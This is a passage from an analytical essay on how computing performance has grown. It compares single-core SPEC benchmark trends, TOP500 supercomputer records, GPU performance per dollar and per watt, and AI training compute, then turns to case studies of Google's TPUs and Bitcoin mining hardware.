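These figures showed faster growth than engineers were then describing in public. Preshing quotes Bill Dally of Nvidia, who put recent growth near 5 percent a year, and describes a graph by Chuck Moore of AMD that showed single-thread performance beginning to fall. AMD's processors may explain some of this pessimism. Preshing's plot looks quite different without Intel's chips, and AMD had designed its newest processor, Bulldozer, mainly for programs with many threads.

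Hennessy and Patterson put growth at 23 percent a year from 2003 to 2011, slightly above Preshing's figure. They warn that the fastest scores since 2007 come from runs with automatic parallelization. If parallelization had inflated the 2011 score by 25 percent, the underlying growth would be about 20 percent a year, still close to Preshing's figure. Their growth rate drops to 12 percent a year after 2011 and 9 percent after 2015.

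An earlier version of the same chart showed much slower growth in the last period. Thompson (2020) gave 4 percent a year for 2015 to 2018 in conference slides, and lecture slides from Simon Fraser University gave 3 to 4 percent. Many people took this as evidence that single-core progress was nearly over. The figure more than doubled when results up to 2022 were included, although some of the increase may come from compilers using the extra cores of newer chips.

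Jones found that performance growth started at a lower rate and slowed less. In *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (Shape of Code, March 2026), he put all the SPEC integer results he could find on one scale and fitted a separate regression line to each version of the suite.

| Suite | Annual growth over its lifetime |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 26.2% |
| 1995 | 25.9% |
| 2000 | 14.2% |
| 2006 (which Jones dates to 2007) | 13.9% |
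| 2017 | 10.5% |

By one estimate, the average desktop computer in 2025 was more than 100 times as fast as in 1992. The first tenfold gain took about ten years, and the second took more than twenty.

### Why the records disagree

The largest difference is in which machines are counted. A line through the fastest machines shows what engineers could build, while Jones's regressions describe the average of all the machines manufacturers submitted. In the 1990s, these included expensive workstations as well as ordinary PCs. As cheap PCs replaced workstations, the average probably grew more slowly than it otherwise would have, even though PCs were improving by 50 percent a year.

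An average of submitted results also differs from an average of computers in use. As Jones observed in Shape of Code's *Median system cpu clock frequency over last 15 years* (2024), manufacturers promote their fastest products, while many customers buy cheaper ones. In his 2025 analysis of 9,161 results from the 2017 suite, about 99 percent were for Intel Xeon and AMD EPYC processors, which are mostly server chips. If his 2026 averages rest on a similar mix, the latest rate is weak evidence about desktop computers.

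The growth estimates also depend on how the lines were drawn. Preshing judged which points counted as mainstream, and someone else might have drawn a somewhat different slope. Jones's lines are reproducible, but they assume constant growth for as long as a suite was in use. His line for the 2000 suite covers years on both sides of 2004, so its 14.2 percent figure cannot be used to date the slowdown. The start and end years of the textbook's periods were chosen after the data were known.

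These choices greatly affect the estimated shortfall. The table projects each earlier growth rate forward eight years and divides the result by what the later rate would give.

| Record | Machines | Earlier growth | Later growth | Shortfall after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preshing | Mainstream | 52% | 21% | 6.1 times |
| Hennessy and Patterson, trend from 1986 | Fastest | 52% | 23% | 5.4 times |
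| Hennessy and Patterson, trend from 1996 | Fastest | 44% | 23% | 3.5 times |
| Jones | Average of submitted results | 26% | 14% | 2.2 times |

The sixfold estimate is reasonable for mainstream processors compared with their recent past. It overstates the effect of the end of Dennard scaling, because the earlier rate was already falling and partly depended on pipelining that could not go much further.

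### Faster transistors and better design

The CPU DB study tried to separate the contribution of manufacturing from that of design. Danowitz and colleagues assembled data on 790 processors from 17 manufacturers. They estimated how fast an old processor would run with newer transistors by raising its clock frequency in proportion to the speedup of one standard circuit between the two manufacturing processes. Because main memory speeds up more slowly than transistors, they also assumed a cache four times as large for every doubling of frequency, to keep the share of time spent waiting for memory constant.

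On this estimate, faster transistors and better design had contributed almost equally to performance since Intel's 386 of 1985. Better design brought a gain of about 100-fold, which implies a total gain of around 10,000-fold. The design gain includes improvements in compilers and other software, so part of it comes from effects like the one on Libquantum. The estimate also leaves out delays in the wires between transistors, which slightly overstates how well the old designs would have performed.

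Faster transistors and better processor designs both continued to improve performance after clock speeds stalled. Transistors still switched faster with each new manufacturing process, but designers used the extra speed to fit more work into each pipeline stage. Danowitz and colleagues compared processors released since 2005 that had similar clock speeds and cache sizes, and found that the newer designs were faster.

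Returns on extra transistors were low, however. With manufacturing held constant, performance in the database grew as the 0.37 power of the transistor count, so doubling the transistors in a processor made it about 29 percent faster. Under Pollack's rule, performance grows as the square root of the transistor count, so the gain would be 41 percent.

Transistor counts continued along the same exponential line after clock frequency and power flattened, while the number of cores climbed. Rupp shows this in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* (2018), which updates a widely copied chart of transistor counts, clock frequency, power, core counts and single-thread performance. For the years to 2010, he used software to read the points off an older published chart, and then added server processors from AMD, Intel and IBM. Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023) extends his transistor counts to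 2021, using the highest count for each year.

Hennessy and Patterson argue that Moore's law has since failed. An Intel processor described in their 2010 edition had 1.17 billion transistors, and they calculate that doubling every two years would have led to 106 billion in 2022. Apple's M2 had 20 billion, about a fifth of that. The choice of chip exaggerates the gap, because the M2 is an entry-level laptop processor. AMD's EPYC server processor already had 19 billion in 2017, almost exactly the number expected for that year at the same doubling rate, although AMD spread them over four pieces of silicon in one package.

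Rupp attributed the remaining growth in SPEC integer scores mainly to compilers that automatically parallelize code and vectorize it (apply one instruction to several numbers at once). This conflicts with the CPU DB comparison for the years up to 2011, and later evidence from Apple's processors also counts against it, at least as a general explanation.

### Cores in 2025 and 2026

Apple released the M5 in October 2025, 17 months after the M4. Notebookcheck reported a single-core score of 4,263 on Geekbench, a popular commercial benchmark, against an average of 3,748 for the M4. The score therefore grew by nearly 10 percent a year. A better compiler is an unlikely cause, because Geekbench comes precompiled. The clock speed rose from about 4.4 to 4.6 GHz, which explains roughly a third of the gain.

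SPEC's 2026 suite allows a comparison between companies. These are official integer results for one copy on one core, from SPEC's report on the M5 Pro and its full list of results:

| Core | Score | Compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Apple M5 Pro | 7.64 | Open-source, ordinary settings |
| Arm Cortex-X925, in Nvidia's GB10 | 5.97 | Open-source |
| AMD Zen 5, in the Ryzen AI 9 HX 370 | 5.00 | Vendor's |
| Ampere eMAG (reference machine, 2019) | 1.00 | Open-source |

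In unofficial tests published in ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite*, Intel's Lion Cove core was about level with AMD's Zen 5, and the Cortex-X925 was roughly 10 percent ahead of both.

The reference machine, which scores 1.00, is a 32-core server chip whose individual cores were slow even when it was new. Calculating growth since 2019 from the rise to 7.64 in seven years gives 34 percent a year, which therefore overstates the improvement.

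Newer chips have extended Apple's lead. In September, *M6 and M5 Ultra benchmark scores set the stage* (Pandey, 2026) reported early Geekbench results in which the entry-level M6 beat every other Apple chip on a single core. In November, *Which AMD CPU Is Equivalent To The Apple M6 Chip* (Rehman, 2026) concluded that the M6 comfortably outperforms the closest AMD processors. HotHardware's *10-Core AMD Zen 6 CPU Crushes Single-Core Test On Geekbench* reported that a pre-production chip with AMD's next core, Zen 6, scored 3,329. That beat every Intel or AMD laptop processor the site had tested but was 22 percent below the M5's score.

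Hennessy and Patterson's figure of 9 percent a year may miss some of the progress in the fastest cores, including Apple's, because every machine on their chart since 2006 has an Intel processor. Apple did not submit the M5 Pro result itself; an individual contributor to SPEC did. But automatic parallelization may overstate progress in the Intel cores.

### A slope change, with one short pause

On the textbook's chart of yearly scores, the best score rose by only 18 percent in the two years from 2003 to 2005, then by 67 percent in 2006, when Intel introduced the Core 2. The 2006 jump equals 1.2 years of growth at the old trend of 52 percent a year, or 2.5 years at the new trend of 23 percent.

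Most of the 2006 rise made up for the two slow years before it. Steady growth of 23 percent a year from 2003 would have produced a score of about 11,250 in 2006, close to the actual 11,865, so the rise did not put single-core performance on a higher path. Scores had also risen by about 70 percent in 1996 and in 2001, when the main source of performance gains was not changing.

Of these measures, only clock frequency nearly stopped rising. Thompson calculated that if clocks had kept rising as they did from 1985 to 2002, a processor in 2018 would have run at about 270 GHz. The actual figure was around 4 GHz, and the M5's 4.6 GHz is only 21 percent above the fastest Pentium 4. Annual growth in single-thread performance slowed in stages, from 58 percent in the decade ending in 1996 to 44, 23, 12 and finally 9 percent.

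The fastest machine on the textbook's chart in 2022 was about 15 times as fast as the one from 2003. If performance had grown 52 percent a year, it would have been about 2,850 times as fast as the 2003 machine, or roughly 190 times as fast as it actually was. At the 44 percent annual growth of the last years before 2003, it would have been about 70 times as fast as it actually was.

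## Records of total computing performance

Single-core performance fell far behind its old trend, but extra cores, accelerators and larger installations could have made up the difference. In 2001 Dongarra, Meuer and colleagues, the editors of the TOP500 list of supercomputers, described such a pattern in *Biannual Top-500 Computer Lists Track Changing Environments For Scientific Computing*. They observed that vendors, architectures and technologies in their field had changed completely over 50 years, while performance seemed to have grown steadily.

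For the years after 2004, the different measures of aggregate performance give different answers.

### Performance per chip

Since 1993, the TOP500 project has ranked the world's 500 fastest listed computers twice a year. It measures their speed in floating-point operations per second (flop/s) on Linpack, a program that solves a large system of linear equations. A floating-point operation is a calculation on numbers with fractional parts. A petaflop/s is 10^15 flop/s, and an exaflop/s is 10^18.

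In *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) divided the scores of newly listed machines without accelerators by their number of processor sockets, each of which holds one processor. Performance per socket grew by a constant 45 percent a year from the mid-1990s to 2014. Individual cores stopped getting faster on the list's benchmark in the late 2000s, but the number of cores per socket rose fast enough to compensate.

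Measured by Linpack, the shift from faster clocks to more cores was smooth, but Linpack favors multicore chips. Testers can choose the problem size and get the best scores from the largest problem that fits in memory, so the work grows with the machine, as in Gustafson's law. By contrast, growth on SPEC's single-core tests roughly halved over the same years.

The amount of hardware in a chip also varies. Japan's Fugaku took first place in 2020 and China's LineShine in June 2026, both using general-purpose processors without accelerators. The core counts and scores in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) imply that each Fugaku chip delivers 2.8 teraflop/s (trillion flop/s) and each LineShine chip 48, a 17-fold gain in six years, or 61 percent a year. But LineShine draws five times as much power per chip, so performance per watt rose only 3.5-fold, or 23 percent a year. Cozma's *TOP500 at ISC'26* (2026)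 reports that a LineShine processor consists of two pieces of silicon in one package and uses 690 watts.

The main data on GPUs come from the research group Epoch AI. Its *Predicting GPU Performance* covers 1,948 models released from 2006 to 2021, all measured at the same precision. Core counts and transistor sizes both followed steady exponential trends, and together they explain almost all the growth in performance. Core count alone accounts for 94 percent of the variation in performance between models. In a 2024 analysis of machine-learning chips, Epoch estimated that performance at 16-bit precision grew 43 percent a year.

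That is close to the rate for ordinary processors in the TOP500 data. But Epoch's main series begins in 2006, after clock speeds had stalled, so it can't show whether performance jumped when users moved from processors to GPUs.

### How lower precision raises the numbers

Computers can store a number in 64, 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits increases rounding errors but makes the circuits smaller and reduces the data they have to move. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a chip can fit many more multipliers at low precision. Neural networks tolerate the rounding errors well, while many scientific simulations need 64 bits.

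Nvidia added tensor cores, which multiply blocks of low-precision numbers, to its data-center GPUs in 2017. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch found that GPUs with such circuits are on average about 10 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, and 12 times as fast with 8-bit integers, as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Charts that mix numerical precisions can exaggerate growth. At 43 percent a year, chip performance rises 36-fold in ten years. If the chart uses the 32-bit speed of the first chip and the 8-bit speed of the last, the rise becomes about 430-fold, which looks like growth of 83 percent a year.

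TOP500 publishes a separate ranking for mixed precision. The program does most of the work on a system of equations with low-precision numbers, then corrects the result until it is as accurate as a 64-bit calculation. These are some of the June 2026 results, in exaflop/s:

| Machine | 64-bit | Mixed precision | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (US) | 1.74 | 16.7 | 9.6 times |
| Frontier (US) | 1.35 | 11.4 | 8.4 times |
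| LineShine (China) | 2.20 | 7.9 | 3.6 times |
| CHIE-4 (Japan) | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 times |

LineShine leads in 64-bit arithmetic, but El Capitan is twice as fast in mixed precision. The combined 64-bit performance of the 500 machines has grown by about 41 percent a year since 2013. At that rate, switching from the table's 64-bit column to its mixed-precision column adds the equivalent of 6.6 years of growth for El Capitan and 9.3 years for CHIE-4, although the hardware is the same.

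The speedup is real for this problem because the final answer is equally accurate. The same is true of a neural network that works as well with 8 bits as with 32. But programs that need 64-bit arithmetic throughout do not benefit from lower precision. Developers can also make each reduction in precision only once, and few remain below 8 bits.

### Performance per dollar

TOP500 does not track what machines cost. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of Epoch AI, compares the 32-bit performance of 470 GPUs with their prices. Performance per dollar grew 32 percent a year from 2006 to 2021, doubling about every 2.5 years. Epoch's 2024 analysis gives about 30 percent a year at a fixed precision.

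Performance per dollar grew more slowly than performance per chip, which is consistent with the rising size and price of the leading chips. Neither Epoch study reports a sudden jump, but both compare GPUs only with other GPUs, so they leave out the one-time gain from replacing CPUs with GPUs.

The best-known long record of performance per dollar is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), where the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy over the 20th century. His curve covers electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil argued that a new technology took over whenever an old one reached its limits, so total performance kept growing exponentially, and the rate of exponential growth itself increased. He gave a doubling time of three years from 1910 to 1950, two years from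 1950 to 1966, and one year by the end of the century.

If Kurzweil is right, the end of Dennard scaling was one more in a series of transitions between technologies, none of which had interrupted the overall trend. The National Research Council accepted in 2011 that performance had grown exponentially throughout the century, but called Kurzweil's exact numbers debatable.

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus reported a major break in the trend around World War II, when electronic computers appeared. He estimated that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard used.

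Technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued in *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change* (2003) that much of the smoothness of Kurzweil's curve comes from the choice of machines and units. An adding machine and a programmable computer do different work, so any common unit requires assumptions about how many simple operations equal a complex one. A mechanical calculator also needs a clerk to operate it, and including the clerk's wages greatly changes the cost per calculation.

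The scale of such a chart also makes large shortfalls look small. On a logarithmic axis covering 15 powers of ten, the sixfold shortfall that Preshing's data imply for single cores by 2012 takes up only 5 percent of the height.

Kurzweil's last growth rate did not hold for GPUs. Doubling every year would have raised performance per dollar about 33,000-fold between 2006 and 2021, but doubling every 2.5 years raised it only 64-fold. The investor Steve Jurvetson extended Kurzweil's chart by switching to Nvidia GPUs for the most recent points, which counts the one-time gain from changing the type of chip as ordinary growth. The curve is good evidence that computing kept improving through several changes of technology, but poor evidence about the few years around each change, because the choice of which machine to plot can hide or create a jump.

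### Performance per watt

Jonathan Koomey and colleagues (2011) found in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, a growth rate of 56 percent a year. The trend held as computers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and it became known as Koomey's law.

In *Moore's Law Might Be Slowing Down, But Not Energy Efficiency* (2015), Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of AMD revised Koomey's earlier estimate. They reported that efficiency at full load had doubled only about every 2.7 years since about 2000, a growth rate of about 30 percent a year. The original trend line covered part of the slowdown but did not show it. After ten years at the lower rate, efficiency is about one-sixth of what the old trend would have predicted.

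The date fits the trend in supply voltages, which began falling more slowly around 1999. Efficiency still grew faster than the theoretical rate of 18 percent a year, because that rate excludes savings from better design, such as shorter pipelines.

Koomey and Naffziger's title refers to efficiency in typical use. Most laptops and phones are idle much of the time, and chipmakers had greatly reduced the power chips use when idle. The battery life of a lightly used laptop could therefore keep improving at close to the old pace. A supercomputer or an AI data center running near full load gains little from lower idle power.

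TOP500 also ranks machines by Linpack performance per watt. The best result rose from 18.4 gigaflop/s (billion flop/s) per watt in June 2018 (Strohmaier, 2018, *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List*) to 73.3 in June 2026. That is only 19 percent a year, close to the theoretical rate, but it partly reflects a change in chipmakers' priorities. Nvidia has been devoting more of each chip to low-precision work, which 64-bit Linpack does not measure. Mixed precision speeds up CHIE-4, which uses Nvidia's B200 GPUs, by a factor of 24.4, and Germany's JUPITER, which uses the older GH200, by a factor of 7.9. Epoch's 2024 analysis found that the efficiency of machine-learning chips, at the precisions they normally use, grew by about 40 percent a year.

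### Whole systems

The performance of whole supercomputers grew much faster than that of their chips, both before and after 2004. Strohmaier and colleagues fitted a growth rate of 91 percent a year to the scores from 1993 to 2008. The curve has no visible bend in the years when clock speeds stalled, so a comparison of the few years before and after 2005 would show no slowdown.

The slowdown appeared first at the bottom of the list. From June 2008, the performance of the machine in 500th place grew by only 55 percent a year. Growth in the combined performance of all 500 machines did not slow until June 2013.

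In 2019, the trade news site The Next Platform reported Strohmaier's explanation for the five-year gap. Companies own many of the machines near the bottom of the list. They are sensitive to price, so when new computers offered less improvement for the money, they bought smaller ones or waited. National laboratories have steady budgets, so they saved for an extra year or two and then bought bigger machines. These machines dominate the list's total performance, and their size made up for slower progress until the laboratories could not stretch their purchases any further. Between 2008 and 2013, the average age of a listed system rose from 7.6 months to more than 15.

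The total therefore grew smoothly in those years partly because of how laboratories spent their money. It would have been a misleading guide to the technology, which was already improving more slowly for companies with fixed budgets.

Strohmaier and colleagues' data on sockets show where the growth came from:

| Annual growth, machines without accelerators | Before 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
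| Performance per socket | 45% | 45% |
| Sockets per system | 29% | 7% |
| Both combined | 87% | 55% |

Adding processors accounted for about 40 percent of the growth in performance before 2008 and about 15 percent afterward, measured on a logarithmic scale. Almost all of the slowdown came from slower growth in the number of processors per machine.

The cause of the slower growth is hard to identify. At the time, some people blamed the recession that began in 2007, but the slower growth outlasted it. In 2019, Strohmaier blamed the end of Dennard scaling. A year later, according to Fulton (2020) in *Top500*, he linked the 2013 slowdown to an economic downturn that led research institutions to postpone replacements. The end of Dennard scaling cannot have acted by slowing progress per socket, because that progress did not slow in these data.

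The end of Dennard scaling could have slowed the growth of total performance by limiting how many processors a computing center could power. Feldman (2017) points out in *TOP500 Meanderings* that a center that has used up its electricity supply must build a new facility or wait for more efficient hardware. The largest power draw on the TOP500 list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 in 2017. If each new processor uses at least as much power as the last, a center can't keep adding 29 percent more of them every year. This explanation fits both the steady performance per socket and the slower growth in the number of sockets, but the list's power data are too incomplete to prove it.

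#### After 2013

Total performance has grown at a steady rate since growth slowed around 2013. It was 1.17 teraflop/s in June 1993, 223 petaflop/s in June 2013, 1.21 exaflop/s in June 2018 and 18.74 exaflop/s in June 2026. Growth averaged 84 percent a year over the first 20 years, 40 percent from 2013 to 2018, and 41 percent from 2018 to 2026. If the earlier rate had continued after 2013, the 2026 total would have been about 32 times as large.

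Growth varies more in individual years. Total performance rose by 23 percent in the year to June 2014, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2014), and by 57 percent in the year to June 2024, according to The Next Platform's *Top500 Supers*. A few very large machines cause much of this variation. In the first half of 2026 the total rose by 25 percent, and one machine, LineShine, accounted for more than half of the increase.

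Accelerators spread widely in this period, and by June 2026 they were in 277 of the 500 machines, but they did not restore the old growth rate. Morgan (2025), in *Top500 Supers*, complained that even accelerators could not bring performance back to the Moore's law line. That line is based on performance doubling every 18 months, or growing 59 percent a year. The usual two-year doubling gives 41 percent a year, the same as the list's growth since 2013.

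The performance of the fastest machine shows a similar pattern. *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers* (Khan, Sim and colleagues, 2021) compares each leader with a projection that starts from the first leader's performance in June 1993 and doubles every 18 months. It puts Tianhe-2A at almost 100 times the projection in 2013, though the machine's score of 33.9 petaflop/s gives only about 55 times, and Summit at 18 times a few years later. By the same calculation, LineShine was at about nine times the projection in 2026.

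The clearest jump in record performance came before the handoff, in 2002, when Japan's Earth Simulator was five times as fast as the previous leader. At the leaders' usual growth of 89 percent a year, that gain would have taken 2.5 years.

Growth at the bottom of the list has slowed a second time. The score needed for 500th place rose by about 52 percent a year from 2014 to 2018, but by only 18 percent a year from 2018 to 2026. Steady growth in total performance now depends heavily on the largest machines. The top five provided 39 percent of the total in June 2026.

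#### More cores and more power

Much of the growth in the speed of the fastest supercomputers came from using more hardware. Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel, the leader in the mid-1990s, had 140 cores, while China's Sunway TaihuLight, 21 years later, had 10.6 million (Hatfield, 2019, *Supercomputer trend data*). TaihuLight was about 550,000 times as fast, but each of its cores was only seven times as fast.

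Power has become a more important factor since 2018. The table compares three machines that each led the list when they were new.

| Period | Performance | Power | Performance per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia (2012) to Summit (2018) | × 7.1 | × 1.1 | × 6.4 |
| Summit (2018) to LineShine (2026) | × 18 | × 4.8 | × 3.7 |

Nearly all of Summit's gain came from better efficiency, helped by a switch to GPUs. More than half of LineShine's gain over Summit, again measured in logarithms, came from drawing more power. Performance grew by about 40 percent a year in both periods, so the totals alone don't show that the main source of growth had changed. LineShine has no accelerators, but El Capitan does, and it also drew more power than Summit, using 3.4 times as much to run 15 times as fast.

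#### What Linpack leaves out

Critics often object that Linpack is unlike real scientific software. Strohmaier and colleagues compared the speeds of the fastest Linpack machines with those achieved by winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for outstanding performance on a scientific application. The winners' speeds were on average about half as high, but from 1993 to 2014 they grew by 85 percent a year, compared with 89 percent for Linpack. The Linpack trend therefore reflected real gains for the best-tuned applications.

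Progress was slower on work that depends on memory. HPCG, another benchmark that TOP500 publishes, spends much of its time fetching data. The best HPCG score rose from 2.9 petaflop/s in 2018 to 22 in 2026, or 29 percent a year, while the best Linpack score grew by 43 percent a year. On HPCG, LineShine reaches only 1 percent of its Linpack speed.

The list also leaves out many of the largest computers. In November 2026, TOP500 (2026) reported only 27 new systems, by far the fewest ever, and the total rose by just 4.4 percent in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (Shilov, 2026) attributes this to AI data centers absorbing new hardware. The owners of these data centers often don't run Linpack, which *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes as a distraction for companies with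 private clusters.

The Chinese news report *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Installed capacity was equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 GPUs. Microsoft's Eagle, which is on the list, gets about 39 teraflop/s of 64-bit Linpack performance from each of its 14,400 H100s. If the world's AI chips were all H100s and ran Linpack equally well, they would deliver about 30 times the total of the whole list. The true 64-bit figure is probably lower, since many AI chips do little 64-bit arithmetic. Even so, the list stopped being a good measure of the world's total computing power some time ago, and its weak growth in late 2026 is not evidence of a general slowdown.

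### Computing used to train AI models

The computation used to train AI models has grown faster since the early 2010s, when researchers began training neural networks on GPUs. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training computation of 123 notable models. Before 2010, it doubled about every 20 months, growing roughly 50 percent a year, which is close to the growth in hardware performance. Since the early 2010s, it has doubled about every six months, growing about fourfold a year. A 2024 update by Epoch AI found growth of four to five times a year.

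The study also describes a jump in late 2015, when companies began training large models that needed 10 to 100 times as much computation as others of the time. That increase equals 1.7 to 3.3 years of growth at fourfold a year.

Accelerators made this growth possible, but improvements in chips account for only part of it. If chips improve by 43 percent a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, better chips account for about a quarter of the growth in logarithmic terms. The rest comes from buying more chips, running them for longer and using lower precision. A switch to a new type of hardware can therefore be followed by faster growth in total computing if the new hardware attracts enough investment. But training compute measures the total computation used to train a model, so its growth can't be compared directly with growth in performance per chip or per dollar.

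### Smooth trends, slope changes and jumps

The dates that separate "before" from "after" differ by row, because each series bent at a different time or not at all.

| Measure | Annual growth before | Annual growth after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per chip: Linpack, processors only | 45% (mid-1990s to 2008) | 45% (2008–2014) | Smooth |
| Per chip: machine-learning chips, 16-bit | No comparable series | 43% | No test of the handoff |
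| Per dollar: GPUs, 32-bit | Series starts in 2006 | 32% (2006–2021) | Smooth, but no test of the handoff |
| Per watt: computers at full load | 56% (trend from 1946) | About 30% (after 2000) | Slope change |
| Systems: 500th on the TOP500 list | 91% (1993–2008) | 55% (after 2008), 18% (2018–2026) | Two slope changes |
| Systems: TOP500 total | 84% (1993–2013) | 41% (2013–2026) | Slope change, delayed by larger purchases |
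| Same machine, 64-bit to mixed precision | Not applicable | 3.6 to 24.4 times at once | Jump from changing the type of arithmetic |
| Compute used to train AI models | About 50% (before 2010) | 300% to 400% | Upward slope change, with a jump in late 2015 |

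## Case studies of specialized chips and rewritten software

Specialized chips and rewritten programs improved performance in one domain at a time, often abruptly. Aggregate records combine many kinds of work, so a sudden gain in one domain can be invisible in the total.

### Why specialization saves energy

A general-purpose core spends most of its energy on handling instructions and moving data, and very little on arithmetic. Mark Horowitz's estimates, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), show how large the difference is:

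| Operation | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Add two 32-bit integers | 0.1 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Access the core's registers | 6 |
| Access the nearest cache | 10 |
| Control one instruction | 20–40 |
| Access the largest cache | 100 |
| Access main memory | 1,300–2,600 |

Controlling an instruction takes 200 to 400 times as much energy as adding two 32-bit integers. Fetching one of the integers from main memory takes at least 13,000 times as much energy as the addition.

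A specialized chip can spread the energy used for control over many operations. If controlling an instruction takes 30 picojoules and each 16-bit multiplication takes 1.1, a chip that needs one instruction per multiplication uses 31.1 picojoules for each. If a single instruction starts 256 multiplications, each takes 1.22 picojoules, about 25 times less. Going from 256 to 512 saves only another 5 percent, so designers can't repeat the large gain by sharing control further, because nearly all the remaining energy goes into the arithmetic.

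Designers can also use numbers with fewer bits, or pass data directly from one arithmetic unit to the next instead of storing and fetching it each time. Google's first TPU used all three methods.

### Google's first TPU

Google's engineers began discussing special chips for the company's data centers in 2006, but decided against them because the few programs that could have used them ran almost for free on spare capacity. In 2013 they projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centers to run the speech recognition. Google then designed, built and deployed the TPU in 15 months.

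The chip handled inference but not training. It had a grid of 65,536 small units that multiplied 8-bit integers and added up the results, with data flowing from each unit to its neighbor. Control circuits took up 2 percent of the chip, compared with about 30 percent of a core in Intel's Skylake processors.

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compared the TPU with two chips Google was using at the same time, an 18-core Intel Haswell server processor and an Nvidia K80 GPU. The comparison used six neural networks that represented 95 percent of the inference work in Google's data centers: two multilayer perceptrons, the simplest type; two LSTMs, which process sequences such as text; and two convolutional networks, which mostly process images.

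The TPU was on average about 15 to 30 times as fast as the Haswell CPU and the K80 GPU. The average is near 15 if all six networks count equally, and near 30 for the comparison with Haswell if each network is weighted by its use. The K80 was at most twice as fast as Haswell on average.

The table shows how many years each speedup over Haswell would take at three annual growth rates: Preshing's 52 percent before 2004 and 21 percent after it for single-thread performance, and the 45 percent for Linpack performance per socket.

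| Network | Speed relative to Haswell | Years at 21% | Years at 45% | Years at 52% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron 0 | 41.0 | 19.5 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| Multilayer perceptron 1 | 18.5 | 15.3 | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| LSTM 0 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| LSTM 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Convolutional network 0 | 40.3 | 19.4 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| Convolutional network 1 | 71.0 | 22.4 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Average, equal weights | 14.5 | 14.0 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
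| Average, weighted by use | 29.2 | 17.7 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

A speedup of 15 to 30 times equals about 14 to 18 years of progress at 21 percent a year, but only 6 to 8 years at 52 percent. For this comparison, 45 percent is the fairest of the three rates because neural networks normally use all 18 of Haswell's cores. At that rate, the TPU's speedup equals roughly 7 to 9 years of progress.

Gains on individual networks ranged from almost nothing to 71-fold, mainly because of memory. The TPU could perform 92 trillion operations a second, but it read a network's weights (the numbers learned in training) from slower memory than Haswell had. It reached 86 trillion on one convolutional network and only 2.8 trillion on the slower LSTM. Memory speed limited four of the six networks, and Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the K80's type of memory would have tripled the TPU's achieved speed.

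Google's limit on response time also widened the TPU's lead over Haswell. On the first multilayer perceptron, Haswell could process 13,194 requests a second without the limit and the TPU could process 280,000, a 21-fold advantage. When answers had to arrive within about 7 milliseconds, Haswell's rate fell to 5,482 and the TPU's to 225,000, a 41-fold advantage.

The gains in energy efficiency were at least as large. Servers with TPUs did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as servers with Haswell processors alone, or 41 to 83 times as much excluding the host computer's power.

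### Later TPUs

From the second generation on, Google's TPUs could also train networks. They used 16-bit floating-point numbers, so their speeds are not comparable with those of the first TPU. The table shows selected generations from 2017 (v2) to 2025 (v7). A pod is a group of TPUs that Google connects to work as one machine.

| | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5p | v7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (teraflop/s) | 46 | 123 | 275 | 459 | 2,300 |
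| Gain over the previous column | – | × 2.7 | × 2.2 | × 1.7 | × 5.0 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes/s) | 600 | 900 | 1,228 | 2,765 | 7,370 |
| Chips per pod | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,960 | 9,216 |

Peak speed per TPU chip rose 50-fold in eight years, or 63 percent a year, compared with the 43 percent a year Epoch AI found for machine-learning chips in general. No gain from one generation to the next was close to the first TPU's advantage over Haswell. The largest gain, to v7, came partly from combining several pieces of silicon in one package.

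Memory bandwidth rose only 12-fold, or 37 percent a year, so programs that spend their time waiting for data gained much less than the increase in peak speed. A whole pod became about 1,800 times as fast, and nearly half of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from adding chips.

### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners changed hardware three times in four years. To add a block of transactions to Bitcoin's shared ledger, a miner's computer has to find a number that gives the block a sufficiently small hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. The only practical method is to try one number after another. The attempts are independent and the hash function never changes, so the task is almost ideal for a specialized chip.

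Bitcoin miners began with ordinary processors and moved to GPUs in 2010. They next tried field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits users can rewire after manufacture, and then chips designed only for mining (Taylor, 2017).

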